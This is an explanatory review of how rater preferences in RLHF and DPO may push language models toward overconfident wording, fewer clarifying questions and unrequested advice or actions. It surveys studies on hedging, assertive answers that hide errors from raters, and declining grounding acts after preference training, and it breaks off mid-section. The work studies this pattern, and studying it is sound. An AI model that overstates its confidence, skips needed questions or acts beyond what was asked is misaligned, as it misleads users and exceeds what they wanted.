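# Rater Preference for Decisive Answers as a Cause of Overconfidence, Unsolicited Advice and Over-Eager Behaviour in Language Models

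## How human ratings train a model, and the claim about decisive answers

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further to respond to questions and requests in ways people find useful. In much of this later training, a person reads two candidate answers to the same message and chooses the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for training a model on such choices. Chat models often sound surer than they should, ask few questions and give advice that nobody requested. One explanation is that the people who judge answers prefer those that sound sure and offer something to do, and training passes this preference on to the model.

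Suppose a user panicking about a presentation writes to a chat model. One reply might be a blunt list: cut the slides, rehearse the opening, breathe slowly. Another might give the same list after a few kind words. The replies differ in tone, but both tell the user what to do.

A reply could instead have asked a clarifying question, which is one the model asks to find out what the user means before it answers, such as when the presentation is or which part of it frightens the user. It could have acknowledged the panic and invited the user to say more without offering a solution, which is called a listening response here. Or it could have offered a tip with a hedge, meaning wording that marks uncertainty, such as "this may not suit you, but". The two lists aren't wrong, because someone five minutes from the stage may want exactly a list of steps, though a user with a week to go may want to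 talk first.

### From a choice to a trained model

Developers train on people's choices between answers because they cannot write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Mathematics and programming need less of this judgement because a computer can often check the result, and developers can train against the check. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a public collection of human comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, points out that human feedback remains important where no such check exists. A reply to a frightened speaker has no such check.

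The standard method has three steps. The first is supervised training, in which developers collect messages paired with good answers and train the model to produce similar answers. The resulting model already behaves like an assistant and is the starting point for the other two steps.

Developers next collect comparisons from raters, the people they pay or invite to judge model answers (many papers call them "annotators" or "labellers"). A rater reads a message and two answers and marks the better one. The form often has grades, from "slightly better" to "much better", but developers commonly record only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that answer to the other. Lambert stresses that both answers may be correct or both may be wrong, and the rater still picks one.

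From many such pairs developers train a reward model, a second model that takes a message and an answer and returns a single number. They fit it with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B. r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives to A and B as answers to the same message, and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50 per cent when they are equal, 73 per cent when A leads by one point, and 88 per cent when A leads by two. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

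The same formula can be used in reverse to convert raters' choices into a difference in scores. Suppose raters pick the firmer of two otherwise equal answers six times out of ten. The best-fitting scores then put the firmer answer about 0.4 points ahead. The reward model is trained on the choices without the reasons for them, so it cannot distinguish points earned by accuracy from those earned by tone. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert lists what developers compress into this one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, together with the rater's psychology, culture and even the on-screen interface.

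In the last step the model writes answers to a large set of messages, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. With nothing to hold it back, this process can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the quantity they maximise is

average score − β × drift

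Here drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the penalty for each unit of drift. A low β allows more optimisation pressure, which is how hard training pushes a model toward high-scoring answers. When Wang and colleagues trained a model this way, they sampled four answers to each message and set β to 0.01.

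The paper also includes a sample answer from before and after training. The prompt asked for a folk melody in ABC notation, which writes music in letters. The starting model wrote a tune and added three short paragraphs of explanation. The trained model introduced its answer as a step-by-step guide to writing such a melody, although the prompt had not asked for a lesson. It explained the notation's symbols, gave the tune, and then explained the symbols again. The sample illustrates the kind of change at issue, but one sample cannot establish how often this happens or which of the raters' preferences caused it.

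Direct preference optimisation (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. Developers use the same chosen and rejected pairs and the same Bradley–Terry formula, but replace the score with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the model in training gives an answer to the probability that the starting model gives it. Fitting the formula raises the chosen answer's ratio relative to the rejected one's. A bias in the pairs can therefore enter the model through DPO as well as through a reward model.

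Lambert shows the effect of DPO on Tülu 3, an open family of models. When asked what RLHF is, the model gave four paragraphs of prose before DPO. After DPO, it gave much the same information as five numbered points, a list of applications and a list of challenges. The new answer was also longer, even though the developers had used a variant of DPO that controls for length.

### Who does the rating

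The early raters were mostly crowd workers, people who take small paid tasks online. In a study by the company Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), each worker chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at every turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. They told the workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies that contained dead web links.

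Professional workforces now generate the datasets for the most popular models, according to Lambert, and companies also collect judgements from users by showing them two answers side by side or asking for a thumbs up or down. Some ratings come from other models. Wang and colleagues name two public datasets from 2023 in which GPT-4 replaced human raters, but note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the judgements used to train the latest models comes from humans.

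HelpSteer3-Preference gives the clearest public description of a recent human workforce. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Raters of scientific questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed software engineering experience, and three to five people judged each pair of answers independently. Wang and colleagues took the messages from collections of real conversations with chatbots, so a rater comparing answers to the panicking presenter would have been guessing what would help somebody else. By contrast, Bai's crowd workers wrote their own messages, as do users who compare two answers inside a product.

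HelpSteer3's raters also judged only the last reply in each conversation. In this single-turn comparison, they weighed two candidate replies without seeing how the conversation would continue. Their written guidelines include reminders that the conversation may continue and that a clarifying question is sometimes the best reply. Under these guidelines, raters should prefer an answer that addresses an ambiguity in the message, and lean slightly toward the shorter answer when two seem tied.

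Other rules in the guidelines have the opposite effect or exclude some cases. An answer earns the top mark for correctness only if it includes every necessary detail and completes any task the message sets. Raters must skip requests for medical advice, and the guidelines' example is a person who asks what to do about feeling depressed or suicidal. Wang and colleagues also removed outlying votes, then discarded pairs on which raters still disagreed widely. This makes the data cleaner, but it can remove cases in which some raters wanted the answer to give the user a plan and others wanted it to make the user feel heard.

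These instructions do not tell raters to reward decisiveness for its own sake. If raters do so anyway, it must be because of how they interpret and apply the instructions. It is hard to establish whether the instructions for commercial models tell raters to reward decisiveness because, as Lambert says, laboratories do not normally release the instructions that buyers and vendors agree on.

### What makes an answer decisive

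A decisive answer commits itself. It can do so in three ways, and these are separable:

- **Confident wording.** "Rehearse your opening aloud and the nerves will settle" is confident. "Rehearsing the opening helps some people" gives nearly the same advice with a hedge.
- **Completeness at once.** The reply deals with the slides, the breathing and the questions from the audience in one go, where another might answer part of the problem or ask something first.
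- **A recommended action.** The reply tells the user to do something. An explanation of why people panic before an audience does not, and neither does a listening response.

An answer can be confident and complete without giving advice, and it can give advice without being either. An encyclopaedia entry on stage fright may cover the subject fully and confidently but recommend nothing, while "You could perhaps ask for a later slot" is a tentative and incomplete answer that recommends an action. An experiment on hedges can therefore show how raters respond to wording, but not whether they like advice.

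An example in Bai and colleagues shows how easily the features occur together. Someone asks how presidential elections work in the United States. One answer contains an apology, an admission of not knowing and a suggestion to use a search engine. The other is a fluent explanation of the Electoral College with mistakes in it, including a total of 270 electors. The actual total is 538, and 270 is the number a candidate needs to win. The researchers considered the honest answer better, but their reward model, which they call a preference model, gave the fluent one a much higher score.

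The score may reflect content as much as confident manner, because the fluent answer contained most of an explanation and the honest one contained none. Bai and colleagues also caution that people wrote both answers, while the reward model had trained only on answers written by models, so the unfamiliar text may have distorted its scores.

Completeness is even harder to treat as a fault, since users often want a full answer. Lambert suggests that longer answers can feel more thorough, more helpful or even more trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. Raters' explanations don't show whether they are responding to this feeling or to a real advantage. Wang and colleagues sorted the words that raters commonly use to justify their choices, putting "complete" and "missing" in a group for correctness and "direct" and "vague" in a group for coherence. Words from each group appeared in about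 half of the justifications. Because the counts cover whole groups of words, they don't show how much weight raters gave to directness or completeness.

### The claim in four premises

The full explanation is a chain, and each link can fail on its own:

1. Raters favour decisive answers more than the quality of those answers warrants.
2. Reward models trained on the raters' choices learn this preference.
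3. Optimisation enlarges it.
4. The enlarged habit then shows in use, as overconfidence, few clarifying questions, unsolicited advice (a recommendation to someone who has neither asked for one nor signalled a wish for one) and actions beyond the request.

Unsolicited advice and excess action are both forms of over-eager behaviour, which means doing more than the user asked for or wanted.

The claim depends on the qualification "more than the quality of those answers warrants". If confident, complete answers are usually better, raters are right to choose them, and a model learns something true from their choices. To find a bias, a researcher has to hold quality fixed or measure it separately. With factual questions, the researcher can compare ratings of the same answer with and without hedges, or check which answers were correct. The presenter's case has no answer key, and the presenter is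 best placed to judge the reply, perhaps some time later.

Raters may not agree on what they are judging. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public set of rated conversations, in which one standard marks a reply down as "evasively non-committal", and the paper treats a rival standard as equally defensible. A low score for that reason could reflect a preference for decisiveness or a fair complaint that the model dodged the question. The paper also describes ratings that reflect no preference at all. One reply that merely repeated the user's question received ratings of 1 and 47, which suggests that someone rated it without reading it.

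The evidence for the four premises is uneven. Researchers have measured raters' choices directly, as well as the scores that reward models give, but they have studied confident wording and clarifying questions more closely than recommended actions. The claim that training enlarges raters' preference is supported by a mathematical analysis and by experiments, mostly on neighbouring traits such as agreement with the user. Researchers have also measured overconfidence, missing questions and excess action in finished models. Attributing those behaviours to the raters is largely inference, because a finished model has been through several kinds of training, any of which might be responsible. The inference is most indirect for agents, systems in which a model edits files or runs programs, because their raters may have judged only conversation. Lambert describes the link from preference data to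 behaviour as largely unaudited, because outsiders can test what a commercial model does but cannot inspect the comparisons that helped to shape it.

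## Do raters prefer confident wording?

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues counted plain statements, certainty markers and hedges in the data that developers use to train reward models. In their example, "It's Nouakchott" is a plain statement about the capital of Mauritania. "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" adds a certainty marker, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" adds a hedge.

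Raters could favour confident wording because they like certainty markers or because they dislike hedges. The evidence is stronger for a dislike of hedges, but this dislike varies between groups of raters, and most studies do not separate the effect of hedging from the effect of answer quality.

### Hedges in four preference datasets

Zhou and colleagues examined four datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Two came from OpenAI, one of which compared answers to questions and the other summaries. The third was Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless replies, for which Bai and colleagues hired crowd workers. The fourth was synthetic, so it is weak evidence about what people like. The researchers marked the texts that contained hedges or certainty markers and compared the chosen texts with the rejected ones.

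| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Certainty markers | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedges and certainty markers were both slightly more common in the rejected texts. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so the first row means that raters chose about 47 of every 100 hedged texts. They chose about 48 of every 100 texts with certainty markers. Zhou and colleagues had expected certainty markers to be more common in the chosen texts.

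Zhou and colleagues also compared the three kinds of wording with each other. Raters chose plain text 9 per cent more often than text with a certainty marker. They chose hedged text 9 per cent less often than plain text, and 8 per cent less often than text with a certainty marker. The researchers conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

Zhou and colleagues describe no control for the quality of the answers, so the counts don't establish that the hedge itself put raters off. Another part of the paper suggests that models hedge more when their answers are less likely to be correct. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to nine models available in 2023, mostly with instructions to signal certainty or explain their reasoning. Answers with certainty markers were correct 53 per cent of the time and hedged answers 32 per cent, where guessing would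 give 25 per cent.

A rater who ignores tone could still favour confident answers. Suppose the rater picks the correct answer whenever exactly one of the two is correct, and otherwise tosses a coin. Given one hedged and one certain answer with the accuracies above, this rater would choose the hedged one only about 40 per cent of the time, which is a bigger tilt against hedges than the one in the four datasets. The example is artificial, since the datasets contain summaries and open conversation, where a hedge may have nothing to do with a wrong answer. A summary may contain a "perhaps" because the original text did. Still, quality alone could account for a gap as small as the one Zhou and colleagues found.

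### What a reward model does with the same wording

Zhou and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of wording by testing the OpenAssistant reward model. They paired questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's", leaving out the city's name. Across 183 such pairs, built from 30 common openings, plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings with certainty markers scored 0.82, and hedged openings scored −1.86.

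The scores put the openings in the same order as the raters' choices, with plain wording first and hedged wording last, but the gaps between the scores are too large. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 3.2 points means that raters would choose the plain opening over the certain one 96 per cent of the time. A lead of 5.9 points means that they would choose it over the hedged one more than 99 per cent of the time. The raters' choices in the four datasets are nowhere near that one-sided.

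One possible reason is that the test replies stopped before the answer, unlike the complete texts in the training data. Bai and colleagues had already suspected that unfamiliar text could distort a reward model's scores. Reward models' preferences can also differ from those of the people whose choices they are trained on. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the two on deliberately altered answers and found systematic differences in their preference rates. The OpenAssistant scores are therefore good evidence that one reward model penalised hedged openings, which bears on the second premise of the claim. They are much weaker evidence of how strongly the raters felt about such openings.

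### How readers take a plain statement

A trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran suggests that raters' taste can still be described as one for confident wording, even if they do not reward certainty markers. Participants in the United States saw hard questions about capital cities and the first words of a reply from an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. They could rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. Each of the 25 participants answered 106 questions.

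Readers relied on Marvin 89 per cent of the time when its reply opened with a certainty marker, 86 per cent when it opened plainly, and about 10 per cent when it opened with a hedge. They treated plain statements almost the same as explicitly certain ones. A model that stops hedging will therefore sound confident to most people, even without certainty markers.

Participants also relied more on answers with more confident wording. They relied on answers worded "I'm sure it's" 88 per cent of the time, "I'm pretty certain it's" 80 per cent, "I believe it's" 64 per cent and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 per cent. Participants were divided over mild wording such as "I believe", and Zhou and colleagues warn that using it heavily could confuse readers more than it informs them.

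However, people can rely less on a hedged answer without liking it less. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" and decides to check has used the hedge as intended, and may be glad of the warning. The game shows what people infer from wording, but not that they would rate the hedged reply lower.

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. The habit is sensible as long as confident speakers tend to be right. To test what happens when they are not, Zhou and colleagues ran three more versions of the game, each with 25 new participants and 50 rounds. Players now saw Marvin's full answer and learned after every round whether they had decided well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one and scored nothing for looking the answer up themselves. Half of Marvin's answers were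 wrong, so a player who always relied on them would finish with zero points.

In the first version Marvin was calibrated, so certainty markers came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones. Players learned the pattern within about 20 rounds and decided correctly 97 per cent of the time overall. In the overconfident version, Marvin gave five wrong answers with certainty markers in the first 20 questions, and players relied on them 73 per cent of the time. Marvin was perfectly calibrated for the remaining 30 questions, but the players' accuracy only rose from 76 to 86 per cent. They also began to rely more often on hedged answers, all of which were wrong.

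The underconfident version instead had five right answers with hedged wording. Players recovered fully from these, with accuracy rising from 66 per cent in the early rounds to 98 per cent in the later ones. They did not recover from the overconfident answers, even with feedback after each decision. The researchers dropped the worst-performing fifth of participants, so ordinary users may do worse than these figures suggest.

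Raters don't get that kind of feedback, and Bai and colleagues did not expect their raters to check many facts, so a rater who believes a confidently worded mistake will often never learn that it was wrong.

### Assertive answers and the errors raters miss

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this directly by changing the tone of answers and counting the mistakes that raters noticed. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the model to respond either in a cautious and uncertain way, as if it did not know the topic, or with authority, as if it knew the topic very well. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline had no instruction about tone.

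Hosking and colleagues collected 1,500 answers and had separate groups of crowd workers rate them. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked whether each answer contained particular kinds of error. A third group rated how assertive and complex the answers were, which confirmed that the instructions had changed these qualities as intended. Because tone may change how many mistakes a model actually makes, the researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and used their judgements as an estimate of the truth.

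Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more when the answer was assertive and fewer when it was cautious. The same happened with inconsistency errors, where an answer misrepresents information in the request. Crowd workers found more factual errors in cautious answers than in the baseline answers, while the researchers found fewer. Hosking and colleagues note that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

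This is the best evidence that raters give confident wording more credit than it deserves, because the experiment measured accuracy separately from the raters' impressions. An obvious weakness is that the paper's own authors estimated the accuracy, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

Assertive answers scored slightly above the baseline for overall quality, and cautious answers scored lowest. Across all answers, rated assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Hosking and colleagues say they cannot tell whether raters think better of an answer because it is assertive or find a good answer more assertive because it is good. Complexity also correlated with quality, at 0.53, and raters tended to see complex answers as assertive.

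The cautious instruction changed the content of answers as well as their tone. It raised the share that refused the request from 3.5 to 24 per cent. The researchers left refusals out of their main results, but caution could make answers worse in other ways. When a prompt asked how to make sloe gin, one model under the cautious instruction said it didn't know much about it and explained how to make ordinary gin. A rater who marks that answer down is objecting to the wrong recipe rather than the cautious tone.

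An earlier part of the same study helps to explain how tone can affect judgements about facts. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though the instructions asked them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters form a quick impression of the whole answer, which then influences each specific score. If so, asking raters to score accuracy separately from style will only partly prevent style from affecting the accuracy score.

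In that part of the study, Hosking and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much each of ten types of error lowered the overall quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency also lowered it, but much less.

### Confidence and evasion in newer data

Newer research covers many traits at once in larger datasets of raters' choices. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025, since revised) analysed three of these datasets. The first was a sample of 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' votes between their replies. The second was MultiPref, in which two experts and two non-experts judged each of 10,000 pairs of replies. The third was PRISM, which has about 8,000 conversations, mostly on controversial and value-laden subjects.

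For every pair of answers, a language model labelled which one showed more of a given trait, such as confidence, or marked the trait as irrelevant to the pair. The researchers then compared these labels with the human choices, using Cohen's kappa (κ), a standard measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.5 here because the toolkit shuffles the order of the answers before labelling. A κ of 1 means that people always chose the answer with more of the trait, 0 means that they chose it half the time, and −1 means that they never did. Some traits separate only a few pairs, so Findeis and colleagues multiply κ by relevance, the share of pairs in which the label favours one answer:

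strength = κ × relevance

In the Arena data, one answer made more confident statements than the other in 43 per cent of pairs. For these pairs κ was 0.23, which means that people chose the more confident answer about 62 per cent of the time. Multiplying κ by that 43 per cent gives a strength of about 0.10. The table gives the strength of four traits. The percentages in brackets, calculated from the published κ, show how often people chose the answer with more of the trait when the two answers differed in it.

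| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes more confident statements | +0.10 (62%) | +0.06 (65%) | +0.10 (61%) |
| Acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 (41%) | +0.01 (53%) | −0.01 (48%) |
| Has a more avoidant tone | −0.07 (17%) | 0.00 (49%) | −0.06 (41%) |
| Is more factually correct | +0.11 (68%) | +0.07 (76%) | +0.13 (76%) |

People chose the more confident answer about three times in five in every dataset. Arena visitors tended to reject answers that expressed uncertainty, but in MultiPref and PRISM the effect was close to zero.

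Arena visitors disliked evasion far more than uncertainty. They chose the more avoidant answer in only 17 per cent of the pairs that differed in avoidant tone, and the answer that admitted more uncertainty in 41 per cent of the pairs that differed in uncertainty. The strengths of −0.07 and −0.05 hide most of this difference because far fewer pairs differed in avoidant tone. A study that counts both saying "I may be wrong about the date" and declining to discuss the date as uncertainty will overstate how much raters dislike honest hedging.

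MultiPref raters did not share the Arena users' dislike of evasive answers. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from Anthropic's collection, which includes harmful requests, and an evasive answer may be the right response to those. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated method to find the features that raters respond to, without choosing them in advance. It too found that preferences depend on the dataset, and that Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. An earlier abstract on a similar method, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, covers six widely studied datasets and reports a dislike of uncertainty.

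The strengths in the table are correlations, as Findeis and colleagues point out. Nobody varied the confidence of an answer while holding its content fixed. In the Arena data, the answers that the labelling model labelled more correct also tended to be more confident, longer and better structured, so raters who cared only about correctness would still have chosen the more confident answer more often than not. The model may also have labelled some answers more correct because they sounded confident, which would exaggerate the overlap between confidence and correctness.

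Confidence is also hard to label. Two of the paper's authors labelled 101 pairs by hand. Where both thought confidence was relevant, they agreed on which answer was more confident 67 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for which was more long-winded. They agreed on whether confidence was relevant barely more often than expected by chance (κ = 0.10). Random labelling errors would mostly make a real preference look weaker than it is. Systematic errors, such as labelling any well-organised answer as confident, could make a preference for organisation look like a preference for confidence.

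Some findings suggest that raters do not simply prefer certainty. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025), which examined a multicultural set of conversations with 21 models, people appeared to prefer well-reasoned and nuanced replies to compassionate, curious or respectful ones. Nuance is broader than hedging, but it often involves saying where a claim stops being true. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people slightly disfavoured answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility or uncertainty, while three AI judges tended to prefer them. Raters may well accept doubt that comes with reasons but reject a bare "I'm not sure".

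### From raters' choices to models' wording

Older models changed in the direction we would expect if raters disliked hedges. Zhou and colleagues compared three models from the GPT-3 family. The original text-prediction model and the version with only supervised training produced more hedges than certainty markers, while the version with RLHF produced more certainty markers. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its original and chat versions, although supervised training could have contributed there. The reversal could happen even if raters don't like certainty markers, because removing enough hedges would leave certainty markers more common.

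Hosking and colleagues saw something similar in the chat version of Llama 2, which was more assertive than the other models they tested at the same level of rated quality. They suggest that RLHF raises assertiveness faster than quality, but they call the evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

The results for newer models are less clear. Findeis and colleagues compared ten later models with GPT-4o on 500 Arena prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both made more confident statements than GPT-4o, with strengths of +0.20 and +0.48. When the researchers repeated the labelling with a different company's model, the strengths were +0.29 and +0.27. For GPT-5.1-Chat, the two labelling models disagreed on the direction of the difference, with one giving −0.12 and the other +0.44. The comparison also didn't measure whether the confidence was justified, as it could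 be if a newer model is right more often than GPT-4o.

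## Why a clarifying question loses to a direct answer

A user who asks about "football" may mean either of two sports. A model can guess which one and answer immediately, or it can ask the user. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) put a question of this kind to GPT-4 and Gemini in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, and both models guessed.

Clarifying questions may lose because of how developers collect comparisons. A clarifying question helps the user only after they reply and the model uses the reply to give a better answer. A rater in a single-turn comparison never sees that better answer, so they compare a finished answer with a question that hasn't led to anything yet. Even a rater who doesn't care about confident wording could reject the question for this reason.

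### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a message has two equally likely readings. A model that picks one and answers is right 50 per cent of the time. A model that asks first will be right more often, though not always, because users sometimes misread the question and models make mistakes even when they know what the user means. Say it is right 95 per cent of the time. Let a right answer be worth 1 to the user and a wrong answer 0, and let c be the cost of the extra turn on the same scale. Asking is better whenever

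0.95 − c > 0.50

so it is worth any cost below 0.45. A short reply would rarely cost a user nearly half the value of a right answer.

Asking is harder to justify when one reading is much more likely than the other. If 90 per cent of users mean soccer, a model that always assumes soccer is right 90 per cent of the time, and asking is worthwhile only if the penalty for it is below 0.05. Nine in ten users would have to answer a question that seemed pointless to them. A model therefore has to judge how ambiguous a message is, since asking more often will help some users and annoy others.

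The calculation also assumes that a wrong guess is final. Often the user can say "no, the other football" and get a second answer. Let d be the cost of reading a wrong answer and correcting it, and suppose the second answer is right 95 per cent of the time. With two equally likely readings, guessing is then worth

0.50 + 0.50 × (0.95 − d) = 0.975 − 0.50d

and asking beats it only if c is below 0.50d − 0.025. If correcting the model is no more trouble than answering its question, the model should guess. Asking makes more sense when a wrong guess would produce three pages to read, or when the user wouldn't notice the mistake. Raters who prefer direct answers to short, simple questions may therefore be right.

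In a single-turn comparison, raters have to imagine the better answer that a clarifying question would lead to. They may not notice that the prompt is ambiguous. A rater who takes "football" to mean soccer sees a correct answer about soccer next to a question that looks unnecessary. Developers often combine several raters' choices by majority vote, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this can produce models that serve only the most widely accepted reading of a prompt. The HelpSteer3 guidelines remind raters that the conversation may continue, but raters still have to guess what the user would have said next.

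### What people choose

Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether raters undervalue clarifying questions, and no human rater compared replies in their experiments. They "speculate" about the cause, saying that single-turn comparisons can lead raters to prefer complete but presumptuous answers.

*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) comes closer to a direct test. It uses ambiguous factual questions, such as one about "young Tom Riddle", a Harry Potter character who appears at several ages in the films. Three people considered each of 100 such questions. They could prefer a list of answers for every reading, or a clarifying question followed by the answer that fitted their reply.

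A majority preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the list in 33, and there was no majority in the other 8. All three people chose the clarifying question in 23 cases and the list in 5. People who favoured the question called it concise and easy to use, while those who favoured the list found it clearer and more specific. The list was never the unanimous choice when the original question had more than three readings, presumably because the list became long.

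These people knew that a fitting answer would follow the question, information that a single-turn comparison leaves out. Their choices suggest that people can value a clarifying question when they know what it leads to. The study had no second group that judged the same questions without knowing this, so it can't show how much the knowledge mattered. It also compared the question with a full list, whereas chat models often give a single guess. The clarifying questions named the possible readings for the user to pick from, so they were easier to answer than open questions.

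There is less evidence from ordinary single-turn comparisons. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had people judge 1,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers blurred all the text except what was under the reader's mouse pointer, so they could record which words each person read.

In one pair, a user asks for interesting flavourings to mix with beef patties. One reply is a question about whether the user wants something like a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other mentions mayonnaise and mustard, and includes a claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon and a promise of other interesting uses for it. The rater chose the second reply.

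The losing reply contained two usable ideas, but it was tentative and worked partly as a clarifying question. Its loss fits the claim that raters prefer decisive answers, but this is one person's judgement of one pair. The rater may have liked the winner's length or its offer of more recipes. Raters in this study often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

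De Langis and colleagues found that raters tended to skip the ends of replies, especially the replies they rejected. A model could try to satisfy everyone by answering first and then asking whether it had understood correctly, but a rater who stops reading halfway won't see the question and can't give the model credit for it.

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) searched for questions in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers judged by an AI. They found at least one question in 13.77 per cent of the preferred answers and 18.35 per cent of the dispreferred ones. If the two groups are equally large, the AI judge preferred about 43 of every 100 answers that contained a question.

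That is a modest tilt against questions, and it has more than one possible explanation. The search counted every question, including polite offers of further help, and did not control for answer quality. The tilt is also not direct evidence of human preferences, and human comparisons could show a similar one or none. But Movva and colleagues list answering directly without clarifying questions among the features that their automated method found in preference data.

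### What preference training does to questions

Shaikh and colleagues went on to study how often models ask questions and which stage of training changes this. They started from the idea of common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share. People build it partly through what the researchers call grounding acts, and the study tracked three of them:

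- A clarification checks what the other person meant, as in "Do you mean your family, or people in general?"
- An acknowledgement signals understanding and does nothing else, as in "I see."
- A follow-up question asks for more about something already understood, as in "Are you happy about the new position?"

Clarifications are clarifying questions in the sense used so far. Acknowledgements and many follow-up questions are closer to listening responses.

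The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. For each message from the human supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write its own next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both sets of messages. On average, the model's messages were 77.5 per cent less likely to contain a grounding act than the human ones.

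| Share of messages with the act | Support: human | Support: GPT-3.5 | Teaching: human | Teaching: GPT-3.5 | Persuasion: human | Persuasion: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% | 12.0% | 11.6% | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.1% | 16.6% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| Clarification | 3.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Results varied widely around the average. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did. Even among people, clarifications made up no more than 4 per cent of messages, so the human standard is an occasional, well-timed question.

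To see whether models ask at the right moment, the researchers compared where the human and the model used each act, measuring their agreement beyond chance with Cohen's kappa. In the support conversations, GPT-3.5's kappa was 0.12 for follow-up questions, 0.03 for acknowledgements and 0, or no better than chance, for clarifications.

People don't agree perfectly about this either. The researchers asked pairs of therapists or counsellors to independently write the next message at 50 points in the support conversations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.36 for follow-up questions, 0.29 for acknowledgements and 0.48 for clarifications, though the last figure is based on only four cases. A model that asks at a different point from the original supporter therefore hasn't necessarily made a mistake, but GPT-3.5 agreed with the supporters much less than the counsellors agreed with each other.

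OpenAI does not publish enough about its training to show where this gap comes from, so Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages. The first stage was supervised training on example conversations, and the second was DPO on UltraFeedback. They saved ten versions of the model during each stage and had every version write the support messages again.

Agreement with the human supporters showed no trend during supervised training, but fell for all three acts during DPO. The correlation between the amount of DPO and agreement was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifications and −0.89 for acknowledgements, where −1 would be a perfectly steady decline.

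This decline shows that the model became worse at choosing when to ask and acknowledge, which is separate from how often it did so. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0 per cent of messages in the supervised model to 16.0 per cent in the DPO model, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1 to 19.1 per cent. Clarifications also rose, from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent, although so few messages contained them that this change may be due to chance.

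The Mistral experiment can't show how human choices affect a model, because an AI supplied UltraFeedback's judgements. Shaikh and colleagues therefore tested existing versions of Llama 7B, another open model, that had been trained on a mixture of three human datasets, including Anthropic's. One version had only supervised training. Two others also had preference training, one with DPO and one with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table gives the share of support messages with each act, followed by kappa in brackets.

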